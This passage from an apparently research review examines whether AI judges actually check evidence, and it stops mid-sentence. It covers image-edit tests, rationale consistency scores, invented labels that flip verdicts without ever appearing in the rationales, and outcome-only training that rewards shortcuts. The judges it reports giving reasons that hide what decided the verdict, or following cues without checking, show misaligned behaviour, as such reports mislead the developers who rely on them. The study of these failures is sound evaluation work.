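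On a set of chart questions, for example, GPT-4o's VGS was 0.27 and 8% of the harmless edits changed its verdict, so π₂ was about 0.35. Its GEDR was 0.58. If the assumptions hold, GPT-4o read the relevant detail correctly in 58% of the original charts but in only about 35% of the edited ones. An auditor who looked only at the VGS would underestimate how well GPT-4o reads the charts it will be given in use.

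Those assumptions are fairly strict:

- The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of that one detail matches the claim.
- The two solutions are equally convincing as text, and the judge scores them on the same scale.
- When the judge misreads the original, it never lands on the false value in the altered solution.

The last assumption can't hold for yes-or-no details, because every misreading gives the false value. Two of the four datasets that Khanbayov and Kurban used have such details.

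If the texts are well matched, a judge that can't see the image has to guess which solution is correct, so its GEDR shouldn't exceed 0.5. A judge whose GEDR is clearly higher is using the image, even if its VGS on the same items is low. The theorem attributes the shortfall to missed edits and unstable verdicts, but it doesn't explain why the judge missed an edit. The judge may have failed to see the new colour, or seen it and given more weight to what it expected. A low GEDR also doesn't prove that a judge can't see the image, since it may look at the image and read it badly.

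Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets, for a total of 36 combinations. They count six of these as false alarms because VGS was below 0.20 although GEDR was above 0.5. The 0.5 threshold is a little low, because one judge reached a GEDR of 0.64 with no image. Only two of the six combinations have a GEDR above 0.64.

One of these two is the most extreme case in the audit. Llama-3.2-Vision judged solutions to 22 questions that asked for the capital of the state highlighted on a map of the United States. Its VGS was 0.00 and its GEDR was 1.00. It scored the correct solution above the altered one every time, yet its pass-or-fail verdict never changed in response to an edit, or even when the image was blank.

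However, the judge did respond to the edits. Its average raw score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 when the image changed, but scores rarely crossed the line between pass and fail. The false alarm came from reducing each score to pass or fail.

Whether this was a false alarm depends on how a developer uses the judge. Comparing the scores of two solutions gives a signal that depends on the map. But the pass-or-fail verdict would have been the same for any map, so a developer who uses only that verdict is relying on an ungrounded one, however well the judge read the image.

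### Removing the evidence

A simpler test is to remove the evidence. If a judge does almost as well without the image, as GPT-4o did in Zou and colleagues' study of informativeness bias, the image contributed little to its accuracy.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this control on 11 judges. Each judge saw a question, an image and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers then replaced every image with a blank one.

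| Image | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 42.6% | 25.9% | 16.7 points |
| Blank | 59.9% | 54.3% | 5.6 points |

Judges caught more wrong answers without images, but only because they became more suspicious overall. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, rejected 86.5% of wrong answers when the image was blank, up from 43.8%, but it also rejected 84.5% of correct ones. Counting only the wrong answers caught would therefore miss that the judges had become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Across four versions of the prompt, Cai and colleagues found this decline in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and prompt, so the judges had been making some use of the real images, though poorly.

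A test should measure whether the judge can tell the right image from a wrong one, not just whether its verdict changes, because a judge may react to a blank image only because it is blank. Khanbayov and Kurban compared blank images with images from unrelated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict on 90% of items when the image was blank but on only 33% when it was the wrong image. A judge that bases its verdicts on what the image shows should change them for the wrong image too. Across the four proprietary judges, the figures were 77% for blank images and 57% for wrong ones, while four open-weight judges changed their verdicts more often for the wrong image (41%) than for a blank one (24%).

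Removing evidence often means changing the instructions too, since it makes little sense to tell a judge to check steps it can't see. Mohammadi separated the two effects by testing all four combinations of evidence and instructions on the support desk. When the judge saw only the reply, it could not detect faults that leave the reply unchanged, whatever its instructions. When it saw every step, its Δ on those faults was +1.00 if it was told to check each step and +0.69 if it was told to judge only the reply. Most of that drop came from minor faults. With the reply-only instructions, the judge still caught every unauthorised refund but only 6 of 50 cases where the agent used the wrong tool.

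### What each test can establish

| Test | What a positive result establishes | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a relevant fact, with a harmless edit as control | The verdict responds to that fact | If the verdict stays the same, whether the judge ignored the fact, misread it, or moved too little to change a pass or fail |
| Compare faulty items with clean originals | The fault itself makes a flag more likely | Which feature of the fault the judge reacted to |
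| Add matched controls and score the stated reason | The judge isn't using the shortcuts that the controls cover | That it isn't using some other shortcut |
| Plant an error and leave the evidence unedited | The judge can use the evidence to tell right from wrong | That its pass-or-fail verdicts will follow the evidence |
| Remove the evidence | The evidence helps the judge tell right from wrong | That the judge reads it thoroughly or correctly |

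All of these tests use planted faults, and real faults may be harder to catch. Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 requests. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step caught 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The model often ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, while the runs with planted faults never did.

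A judge that scores well on a test may still do poorly when it is used for a different task. VisualPRM-8B, a model trained to grade reasoning about images, had the second-highest average VGS of the nine judges that Khanbayov and Kurban tested. When it had to pick the best of several solutions to chart questions, it chose one that contradicted the chart 42% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on this task, even though its VGS on the same charts was only 0.04.

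## Do a judge's written reasons show what it checked?

A judge's rationale can contain information that its verdict doesn't. Mohammadi's Llama judge, for example, usually named the faulty step even though its verdicts were useless. Most people who use a judge have no planted faults or edited images to test it with, so it matters how much they can learn from its rationale.

One way to find out is to compare the judge's reasons with those of human experts who judged the same work. Another is to add something irrelevant to the prompt, see whether it changes the verdict, and check whether the judge's reasons mention it.

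### Scoring a judge's reasons against human reasons

Wang and colleagues started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human experts chose between two responses and explained why. They took 250 pairs from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the explanations for each pair into atomic reasons, single points that stand on their own. It merged duplicates, removed vague remarks such as "B is better", and kept only points about a fault in one of the responses. Wang and colleagues kept pairs with three to seven reasons, averaging 4.37 per pair. They checked 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful to the original explanations.

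The judge sees the same pair, lists five reasons in order of importance, and gives its verdict. Another model, the matcher, then compares the judge's list with the human one. For each human reason, it gives a score of 1 if the judge names the same fault with the same key details, and 0 if the judge leaves the fault out, contradicts it or mentions it only vaguely. Partial matches score in between. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of DeepSeek R1 both picked the right story. The experts had complained that a story confusingly had two different characters called Hinata. Gemini wrote only that the story "has a Hinata dragon", which earned 0.25. It missed the other two human reasons, so its total was 8.3% of the possible 3 points. DeepSeek matched all three reasons.

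Each reason can count only once. Without that rule, a judge could write "B follows the instructions better" and get credit for every human reason that involves an instruction. If *sᵢⱼ* is the score for matching human reason *i* with judge reason *j*, the total for a pair of responses is the best that any one-to-one matching π can achieve:

S = max over π of Σ *sᵢⱼ*, summed over the matched pairs (*i*, *j*) in π

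Rationale consistency (RC) is this total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all *N* pairs of responses:

RC = (1/N) × Σₖ (Sₖ / number of human reasons for pair *k*)

For the advertisements, o3 matched three of the four human reasons and missed a complaint that A used hashtags, so its score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. o3-mini matched none and scored 0.

Limiting a judge to five reasons stops it from raising its score by listing everything it can think of. The limit also keeps the highest possible score slightly below perfect, because a judge with five reasons can recover at most 5/7 of a list of seven.

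### What the models scored

Wang and colleagues ran 19 models through this test. Outcome accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the experts' choice, differed little between models, with most scores between about 0.76 and 0.82. Rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4, so even the best models recovered only around two in five of the experts' reasons. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but also had much lower rationale consistency.

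A score that depends on a matching model could reflect that model's quirks. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing scores from two matchers, Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek R1. The scores were almost identical, with an R² of 0.983, where 1 would mean one matcher's scores predict the other's perfectly. They also built a second dataset of 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators. The rankings of nine models on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order.

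| Judge | RC on HelpSteer3 pairs | RC on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.293 | 0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.288 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.282 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | 0.177 |

The correlation comes mostly from the gap between stronger and weaker judges. The same four models lead both columns, but in a different order, and GPT-5 drops from first to third. So the measure separates GPT-5 from o3-mini, but it is little help in determining which of two strong judges gives better reasons.

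The agreement between matchers is also weaker support than an R² of 0.983 suggests. The R² compares averages over many pairs, which can agree even when individual matches don't, and two matchers can make the same mistakes. One of Wang and colleagues' examples counts a doubtful match as a hit. The experts complained that a response disabled all imports in a program when the user wanted to stop only one kind, while the judge complained that the response didn't mention having to adjust imports by hand.

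Strong models do much better on a similar measure. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) count how often a judge reaches the right verdict with a rationale that misses the main reasons for it, which they call spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, this affected 5.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's right verdicts, 11.7% of those from GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, and 59.0% of those from RRM-32B, a specialised reward model. All three judges were between 74.7% and 78.1% accurate.

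The two sets of results are compatible. Lai and colleagues look only at right verdicts and score, yes or no, whether the rationale captures the decisive points. Wang and colleagues measure how much of the whole list the judge recovers. A strong judge can usually name the main fault and still miss most of the others. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales in *R-Align* and also decided whether each judge's rationale agreed with them, so its own score of 5.6% probably makes it look better than it is. It worked from human reviews on HelpSteer3, but on two other benchmarks it saw only the right answer and wrote reasons to fit.

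Lai and colleagues also conclude that models give sounder rationales when they reason at length before answering. That holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek V3.2's rate of spurious correctness rose from 24.9% without extended reasoning to 29.5% with it.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure of 0.4 describes the frontier models of a year ago. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used GPT-5.5 for similar matching in October 2026, but they scored small judges they had trained themselves.

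### Where the score and the checking come apart

A low score doesn't prove that a judge failed to check, because it may have found real faults that the experts didn't list. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The name mixes up two of her ministers, Geoffrey Howe and Douglas Hurd. One of the human evaluators pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 left this remark out of the list because it didn't criticise either response. When GPT-5 later judged the pair, it reasonably complained that response A had switched to Howe without considering Douglas Hurd, but it got no credit for this.

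It didn't lower GPT-5's score either, because rationale consistency measures only recall, the share of human reasons that the judge recovers. Li and colleagues use F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's own reasons that match. Wang and colleagues show four reasons from GPT-5 for this pair, and three of them match the three human reasons. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.75, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.86. F1 discourages padding, but it also penalises a judge for noticing something that the experts missed or left out.

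Some of the disagreement is about taste. In the same conversation, response A explained that someone "mesmerized" by Thatcher was speaking metaphorically. The experts found the explanation irrelevant, while DeepSeek R1 praised it and scored 0. R1 reached the wrong verdict by the experts' standard, but its reasons refer to what the response says, so it had evidently read that part. On the advertisements, o3 lost a quarter of the marks for leaving out the view that hashtags don't belong in adverts, which checking couldn't have established.

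Wang and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They try to keep opinion out of the lists by including only points tied to concrete evidence, and the similar ranking on the second dataset gives them some support. They also report that judges trained to match human reasons became more accurate, which would be surprising if the reasons were arbitrary. But they don't report how one human expert scores against another's list, so we can't tell how far 0.4 is from what a careful person would get.

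Conversely, a judge can give the right reasons without having checked them. The matcher receives only the two lists of reasons, not the responses, so its result doesn't show whether the judge counted the characters or guessed that a slogan was too long. Breaking a length limit and leaving out something the user asked for are common faults, so a judge that routinely alleges both will sometimes be right. The instruction to give no credit for vague statements makes it harder to get credit by guessing, but still possible.

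Mohammadi dealt with a similar problem by subtracting the rate at which a judge flags clean runs. Here, one could match each judge's reasons against the human list for an unrelated pair and subtract that score. Wang and colleagues don't report doing this, though o3's reasons are probably too specific to be explained as general complaints.

### Labels that move the verdict but not the rationale

Comparing a judge's reasons with a human list can't show whether those reasons decided the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits*, by Marioriyad and colleagues, tests whether they did by adding a label to each response without changing the responses. A typical label is "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)." The other response gets the opposite label, and a second run swaps the two.

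The labels were invented and covered six attributes:

- source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown)
- date (1950 or 2025)
- the author's age
- the author's gender
- the author's ethnicity
- the author's education

Six models judged 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. For each pair, the model gave the number of the response it thought was better and a brief reason.

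The verdict shift is the difference in how often the judge picks the first response under the two arrangements. If it picks the first story 55 times out of 100 when that story has the 2025 label and 39 times when it has the 1950 label, the shift is 16 points. At least 16 verdicts changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The acknowledgement rate is the share of all rationales that mention the label. The table gives both for the stories.

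| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Date mentioned | Shift towards "educated" | Education mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku switched its choice on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories when their dates were swapped, and none of its rationales mentioned a date. For each of those pairs, it gave reasons for preferring one story and then for preferring the other, although neither story had changed.

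Across all labels and judges, Marioriyad and colleagues found that verdicts shifted by an average of about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench. The label appeared in 10% of rationales on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench. Labels for source and age also shifted verdicts but almost never appeared in the rationales. GPT-4o favoured an answer labelled as an expert's over one of unknown origin by 18 points, but the expert never appeared in its rationales.

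Gender labels are a useful control. They produced shifts between −6 and +4 points with no consistent direction, so merely adding a sentence about the author doesn't move many verdicts one way; the effect depends on the sentence's content.

Some use of these labels could be defensible on ELI5, because an explanation from 2025 is more likely to be up to date than one from 1950. But if a judge relied on that reasoning, its rationale should mention it. Only Gemma and Qwen often did. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned them in 57% and 76%. Although both judges often mentioned the date, it still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points, respectively.

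Marioriyad and colleagues present this as a difference between open-weight models, whose rationales sometimes cite a cue, and closed models, whose rationales almost never do. Three models of each type are weak evidence for such a difference. Llama 3 is open-weight, but it never mentioned the date and mentioned education in only 7% of its ELI5 rationales, putting it closer to the closed models than to Gemma and Qwen. Even Gemma and Qwen rarely mentioned the labels when they judged stories.

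Mentioning a label in a rationale doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 rationales and Gemma in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen's verdicts by only −3 points and Gemma's by 0, though changes in individual verdicts may have cancelled out. Someone relying on the rationales to identify bias would have suspected Qwen of ethnic bias and missed Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent work.

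The instructions may partly explain why the rationales omit the label. Judges had to give a verdict first and then explain why the chosen response was better, which invites remarks about its qualities. A judge that reasons first, or that has to say what influenced it, might disclose more. The models are also old by now. A judge swayed by a label may well have read both stories, so the experiment shows that rationales omit a decisive factor, but it doesn't show that the reasons they give are false.

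A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open-weight judges two paraphrases of the same summary and varied the labels giving each one's source. Even when the verdict stayed the same, much of the explanation changed. The measure compares the overall similarity of two texts, so it can't separate new reasons from new wording, but the explanations depended at least partly on the labels.

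### What a rationale is evidence of

A judge's rationale is poor evidence that its verdict is right, even when it makes clear what the verdict was. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences and reasons for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and ran 12 judges on the same pairs. They then showed people a sample of the judges' rationales, without the task or the responses, and asked which response each one favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers identified that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. Someone who reads only the rationale therefore gets little warning that the verdict is wrong.

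By an automatic measure, the rationales for right verdicts did cover more of the reasoning people had written, at 36–39% compared with 21–23% for wrong verdicts. Some gap is inevitable, because a rationale for choosing response A will share few of a person's reasons for preferring B. Mikhailov and colleagues also didn't check the measure against human judgement, and they note that people may have left out other valid reasons.

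Precise detail isn't a reliable sign of checking either. Before any special training, one of Wang and colleagues' judges cited something concrete in 94% of its reasons but recovered only a quarter of the experts' reasons. In one case, it took a command-line option called `--no-imports` from a response and praised the response for correctly identifying it, though according to the experts the option doesn't exist.

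A claim in a rationale that contradicts the work, like the silver laptop that was really black, is strong evidence that the judge didn't check that point or that its check failed. A claim that only repeats the response's description of itself, like o3-mini's about the heading, is almost no evidence of checking. The best evidence of checking is a claim that is true, specific and absent from the response. For example, o3 couldn't have copied its slogan lengths from anywhere, and it is unlikely to have guessed them. But readers have to count the characters to confirm the lengths, and only a test with edited slogans could show whether length decided the verdict.

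## Why do judges skip the checking?

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Training may reward only the verdict, not the work behind it. Superficial cues may predict the right verdict so well that checking adds little accuracy. The judge may be unable to solve the problem itself, which leaves it nothing to check the answer against. Or it may have so many criteria to assess that it examines none of them closely. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same judge, but they call for different fixes.

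### Training that rewards only the verdict

Developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning. In outcome-only training, the judge earns a reward when its verdict matches the human label, whatever reasons it wrote. A common algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair of responses, with some randomness so that they differ.
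2. Each judgment earns a reward, such as 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the judgment's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes the text of judgments with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely, in small steps.

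As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a judge writes eight judgments of the slogans. In four it counts the characters, and in the other four it goes by appearances. Three of each four reach the right verdict, since counting can also go wrong. The average reward is 6/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433, so the advantages are:

- right verdict: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.58
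- wrong verdict: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73

All six correct judgments get an advantage of 0.58, including the three made without checking anything. The advantages within each set of four add up to zero, so they don't favour checking.

The result changes if checking makes verdicts more accurate. Suppose the judge checks by counting in only three of the eight judgments and gets all three right, while three of the five unchecked ones are right. The advantage then averages 0.58 with checking and −0.35 without it, so training reinforces checking even though the reward depends only on the verdict. Outcome-only training therefore reinforces checking only if checking gets more verdicts right than methods that take less work.

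The algorithm also gives every word of a judgment the same advantage, so a false reason in a correct judgment is reinforced as strongly as a true one. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which presents a model that grades mathematical proofs, warns that this can turn occasional bad reasoning into a habit. In Jiao, Zeng and colleagues' *Think Twice* (2025), a judge trained without a penalty for breaking the required format learned to skip its reasoning and output only the final answer.

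Three studies measured what happens to a judge's reasons when training rewards only the verdict. Chen and colleagues, who developed the reward model STEP-GRM, used two measures. Process consistency is how well the judge's criteria match those in human reviews, and local accuracy is how often the judge picks the right winner on the matching criteria.

| Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
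| Chen and colleagues | Outcome accuracy | 72.75% | 74.93% |
| | Process consistency | 30.18% | 27.43% |
| | Local accuracy | 58.62% | 54.28% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 |
| | Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge | Outcome accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| | Right verdicts with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 46.9% |
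| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge | Outcome accuracy | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| | Right verdicts with unsound reasons | 45.8% | 44.6% |

The decline isn't limited to GRPO, since Lai and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare judgments within a group. But outcome-only training doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse. Their smaller judge hardly changed on HelpSteer3, and on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, it gave the right verdict for sound reasons more often after training (66.1%, up from 62.4%).

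Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the reward causes the decline. They trained a second judge the same way, but it also had to match the human reasons to earn its reward. The two judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, but the second judge's rationale consistency rose to 0.372. In the first judge, which was rewarded only for its verdicts, the share of reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues conclude that this judge replaces laborious verification with easier cues, and often picks a winner before finding reasons to praise it.

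Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training. They compared the judge's verdict on each criterion with the verdict of a separate model that saw only that criterion. When they left this comparison out of the reward, the judge and the separate model agreed less and less, while the judge's final verdicts kept improving. This suggests that the judge was adjusting its verdicts on individual criteria to fit its overall choice.

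These measurements cover only the judge's written reasons, though. A judge that isn't rewarded for its reasons may write worse ones without changing how it reaches its verdicts. Testing the judge on planted faults before and after training would show whether it also checks less. This kind of outcome-only training also can't be the whole explanation, because the table shows that the reasons were already poor when it began.

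### Cues that usually agree with the label

An easily spotted cue can be a viable alternative to checking only if it often points to the right answer. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. Response A is sympathetic and gives its advice in a bulleted list, while response B is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A judge that prefers bulleted lists and a judge that values sympathy would both pick A, so they would receive the same outcome reward, which depends only on the verdict.

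Judges can sometimes be more accurate by following a cue than by trying to check the evidence. On one of Zou and colleagues' benchmarks, always choosing the more informative answer would have been more accurate than judges that could see the images. If developers trained those judges on similar pairs and based the reward only on whether the verdict was correct, the judges could get more reward by following that rule than by continuing to judge as they had.

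There is good experimental evidence that cues change verdicts. For example, invented dates reversed most of Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories. How judges come to rely on cues is less certain. Wang and colleagues found that reasons about format, length or tone became much more common under outcome-only training. This fits the idea that judges learn cues because the cues predict the label, but the experiment didn't vary how well they predicted it. A direct test would train two judges on similar sets of pairs, with the longer answer usually winning in one set and winning half the time in the other.

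### Judges that can't solve the problem

A judge that can't work out the answer may have to go by whether a response sounds plausible. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge depends on knowing the answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and human experts marked the answers. Five of the models then had to judge which of two answers was correct.

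Each judge did this with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table gives Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with the experts beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Not solved, no reference | Not solved, own reference | Not solved, human reference |
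|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions it had failed to solve. Giving GPT-4o a human reference raised its κ on these questions from 0.30 to 0.83, so it had struggled mainly because it lacked a correct answer, not because the questions were harder to judge for other reasons. Its own answers didn't help because they were wrong.

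The reference has to be correct, but a human doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall κ was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. Unverified references are risky. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 GPT-4 answers that came with the maths and reasoning questions, they found 15 incorrect or inconsistent.

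This experiment shows that judges do badly when they don't know the answer, but not how they reach their verdicts. They may rely on plausibility, or they may work through the problem, get it wrong and grade against their own mistake. The second is an error but not lazy judging.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model the latter possibility (they are a different group from the one behind STEP-GRM). In their model, a judge without a reference solves the problem itself and accepts a response if the answers match. Let *c* be the probability that the judge solves the problem and *k* the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a correct response with probability *c*. It accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly. The probability that it scores a correct response above a wrong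 one, counting ties as half, is then:

AUROC = ½ × (1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1))

If the judge does no better than guessing when it solves the problems itself, *c* = 1/*k* and the AUROC is 0.5. When a judge tends to share the mistakes of the model it grades, the formula gives an upper limit. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of a set of five-option research maths questions, which gives a limit of 0.54, and its measured AUROC was 0.49. On factual questions with free-form answers, it solved 56.7%, which gives a limit of 0.78, and its AUROC was 0.74. DeepSeek-V4-flash had an AUROC of 0.76 on graduate science questions, where it solved 73%, and 0.31 on the maths questions, where it solved 8%. These results fit the theoretical model, but the measured AUROC exceeded the limit in one of the five comparisons with the formula, and the experiments were small, with 198 to 360 graded answers per task in the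 main runs.

Being unable to solve a problem doesn't force a judge to skip the checking, because checking can be easier than solving. A wrong unit, for example, can expose a wrong answer to someone who couldn't have found the right one. For this reason, Chen, Wei and colleagues restrict their model to questions with a single right answer and no rubric or outside evidence. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to hard maths problems and consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. They therefore did better than if they had approved every step, which would have made the two shares equal. Gemini 3 Flash could solve few of Elasky and colleagues' puzzles but often verified answers to them.

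Missing steps may be a harder case. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges had to decide whether an answer followed from a worked solution. When the researchers deleted a required calculation, the judges still passed the solution 78–99% of the time. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a missing step. The researchers say this is because an invented fact is visible on the page, while finding a missing step requires reconstructing the derivation. The judges may be unable to do this, or they may be able to but skip it. Asking them to do the missing calculation would help show which is true.

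The evidence that judges fall back on plausibility is weaker. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered reasoning step, it used phrases like "directly follows". But a judge would probably use such phrases whenever it accepts a step, whatever its reason. The altered steps it missed also tended to contain words like "let" and "substitute", while those it caught more often contained fractions or roots. The judge may accept steps that sound routine, or it may find explicit formulas easier to check.

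### When a reference answer doesn't help

A judge can also ignore a reference that contradicts the answer it would have given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against the reference. Under that instruction, an answer that matched the wrong reference counted as correct.

On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the level of chance. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but its version with extended reasoning fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models without extended reasoning weren't consistently better than smaller ones. When the replacement was a wrong answer that the judge itself had given, accuracy hardly fell, so the judges could follow the instructions but departed from them when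 the reference conflicted with their own answers.

Random replacements can be absurd, so a judge has some reason to reject them. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's score still fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. This matters in practice because a correct reference may describe something that has changed since the judge was trained.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose references helped most on questions the judge had answered wrongly. One likely reason is that their references were true and included full working, which could lead a judge to revise its answer, while Lee and colleagues' references were false and gave only a name or term. Judges may also be less likely to abandon a memorised fact than the result of a calculation.

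### Too many criteria at once

Jiao and colleagues at NVIDIA call it "judgment diffusion" when a judge considers many criteria in one pass and examines none of them in depth. They illustrate it with RRM-32B, a reward model that reasons before its verdict. They had GPT-4o sort the sentences in RRM-32B's judgments by topic, using 100 examples from each area. On code, only about 25% of the text concerned whether the program worked, and the rest covered other matters, such as clarity of writing.

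An alternative called branch-and-rethink judges in two passes. In the first, the model chooses one to three criteria from a fixed list and notes possible faults in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses using those notes and picks a winner. When judging code, over 75% of the model's text was about whether the program worked and whether its calculations were right.

This comparison is weak evidence about the cause of missed checks. The 75% covers two topics and the 25% only one, and the new model is instructed to narrow its focus. The percentages also don't measure how much a judge wrote about a topic or whether it checked anything.

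The experiments in which Jiao and colleagues removed parts of the method are more useful. Without the second pass, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one benchmark fell by 3.7 points. With a second pass but no chosen criteria to guide it, accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points, so the benefit doesn't come only from looking twice. Putting both passes into a single instruction also lowered accuracy. Accuracy declined with a third and fourth pass, and Jiao and colleagues suspect that this is because the model starts to invent faults.

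So a focused second look makes verdicts more accurate. But these experiments measured only whether the verdicts were right, so the idea that judges skip checks because their effort is divided remains a conjecture. Jiao and colleagues also trained their model on outcomes alone, so its reasons could have become less sound as its accuracy improved.

### The fix each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What experiments support | What remains conjecture | Predicted fix |
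|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only training | It often makes written reasons worse | That the judge also checks less | Reward sound reasons as well as right verdicts |
| Cues that agree with the label | Cues change verdicts | That judges learn them because they predict the label in training | Train on pairs where the cue points to the wrong answer |
| Inability | A correct reference greatly improves verdicts on problems the judge can't solve | That the judge falls back on plausibility | Supply a verified reference or a tool that can find the answer |
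| Judgment diffusion | A second pass focused on a few criteria improves accuracy | That divided effort causes missed checks | Judge a few criteria at a time |

The toy case shows why rewarding reasons should help. All six right judgments start with an advantage of 0.58. If only the three that counted characters were rewarded, their advantage would rise to 1.29, and the advantage of the three that didn't would fall to −0.77. But this works only if the judge sometimes checks successfully, because otherwise none of the eight judgments would be rewarded and there would be nothing to reinforce.

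The explanations also predict different effects from a long, detailed list of criteria. It should help if judges fail because they don't know what to look for, but it could make things worse if they fail because their effort is already spread too thin.

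## Does a checklist or rubric make a judge check?

A rubric replaces one broad question about a response with several narrow ones. For the slogans, "Which set is better?" might become "Does every slogan name the product?", "Is every slogan within 100 characters?" and "Does the text use the idea of playing in advance?" These questions are meant to make the judge reread the text, because it can't answer them from an overall impression.

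A judge can still answer a narrow question without checking the evidence, for example by trusting the heading "Under 100 Characters" rather than counting the characters. So a twenty-item checklist could make a judge check, or it could just produce twenty unchecked verdicts instead of one.

### From criteria to a score

Someone, or a model, first writes the criteria. The judge then gives a verdict on each one, and a formula combines them. The usual formula is a weighted sum. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, uses this version:

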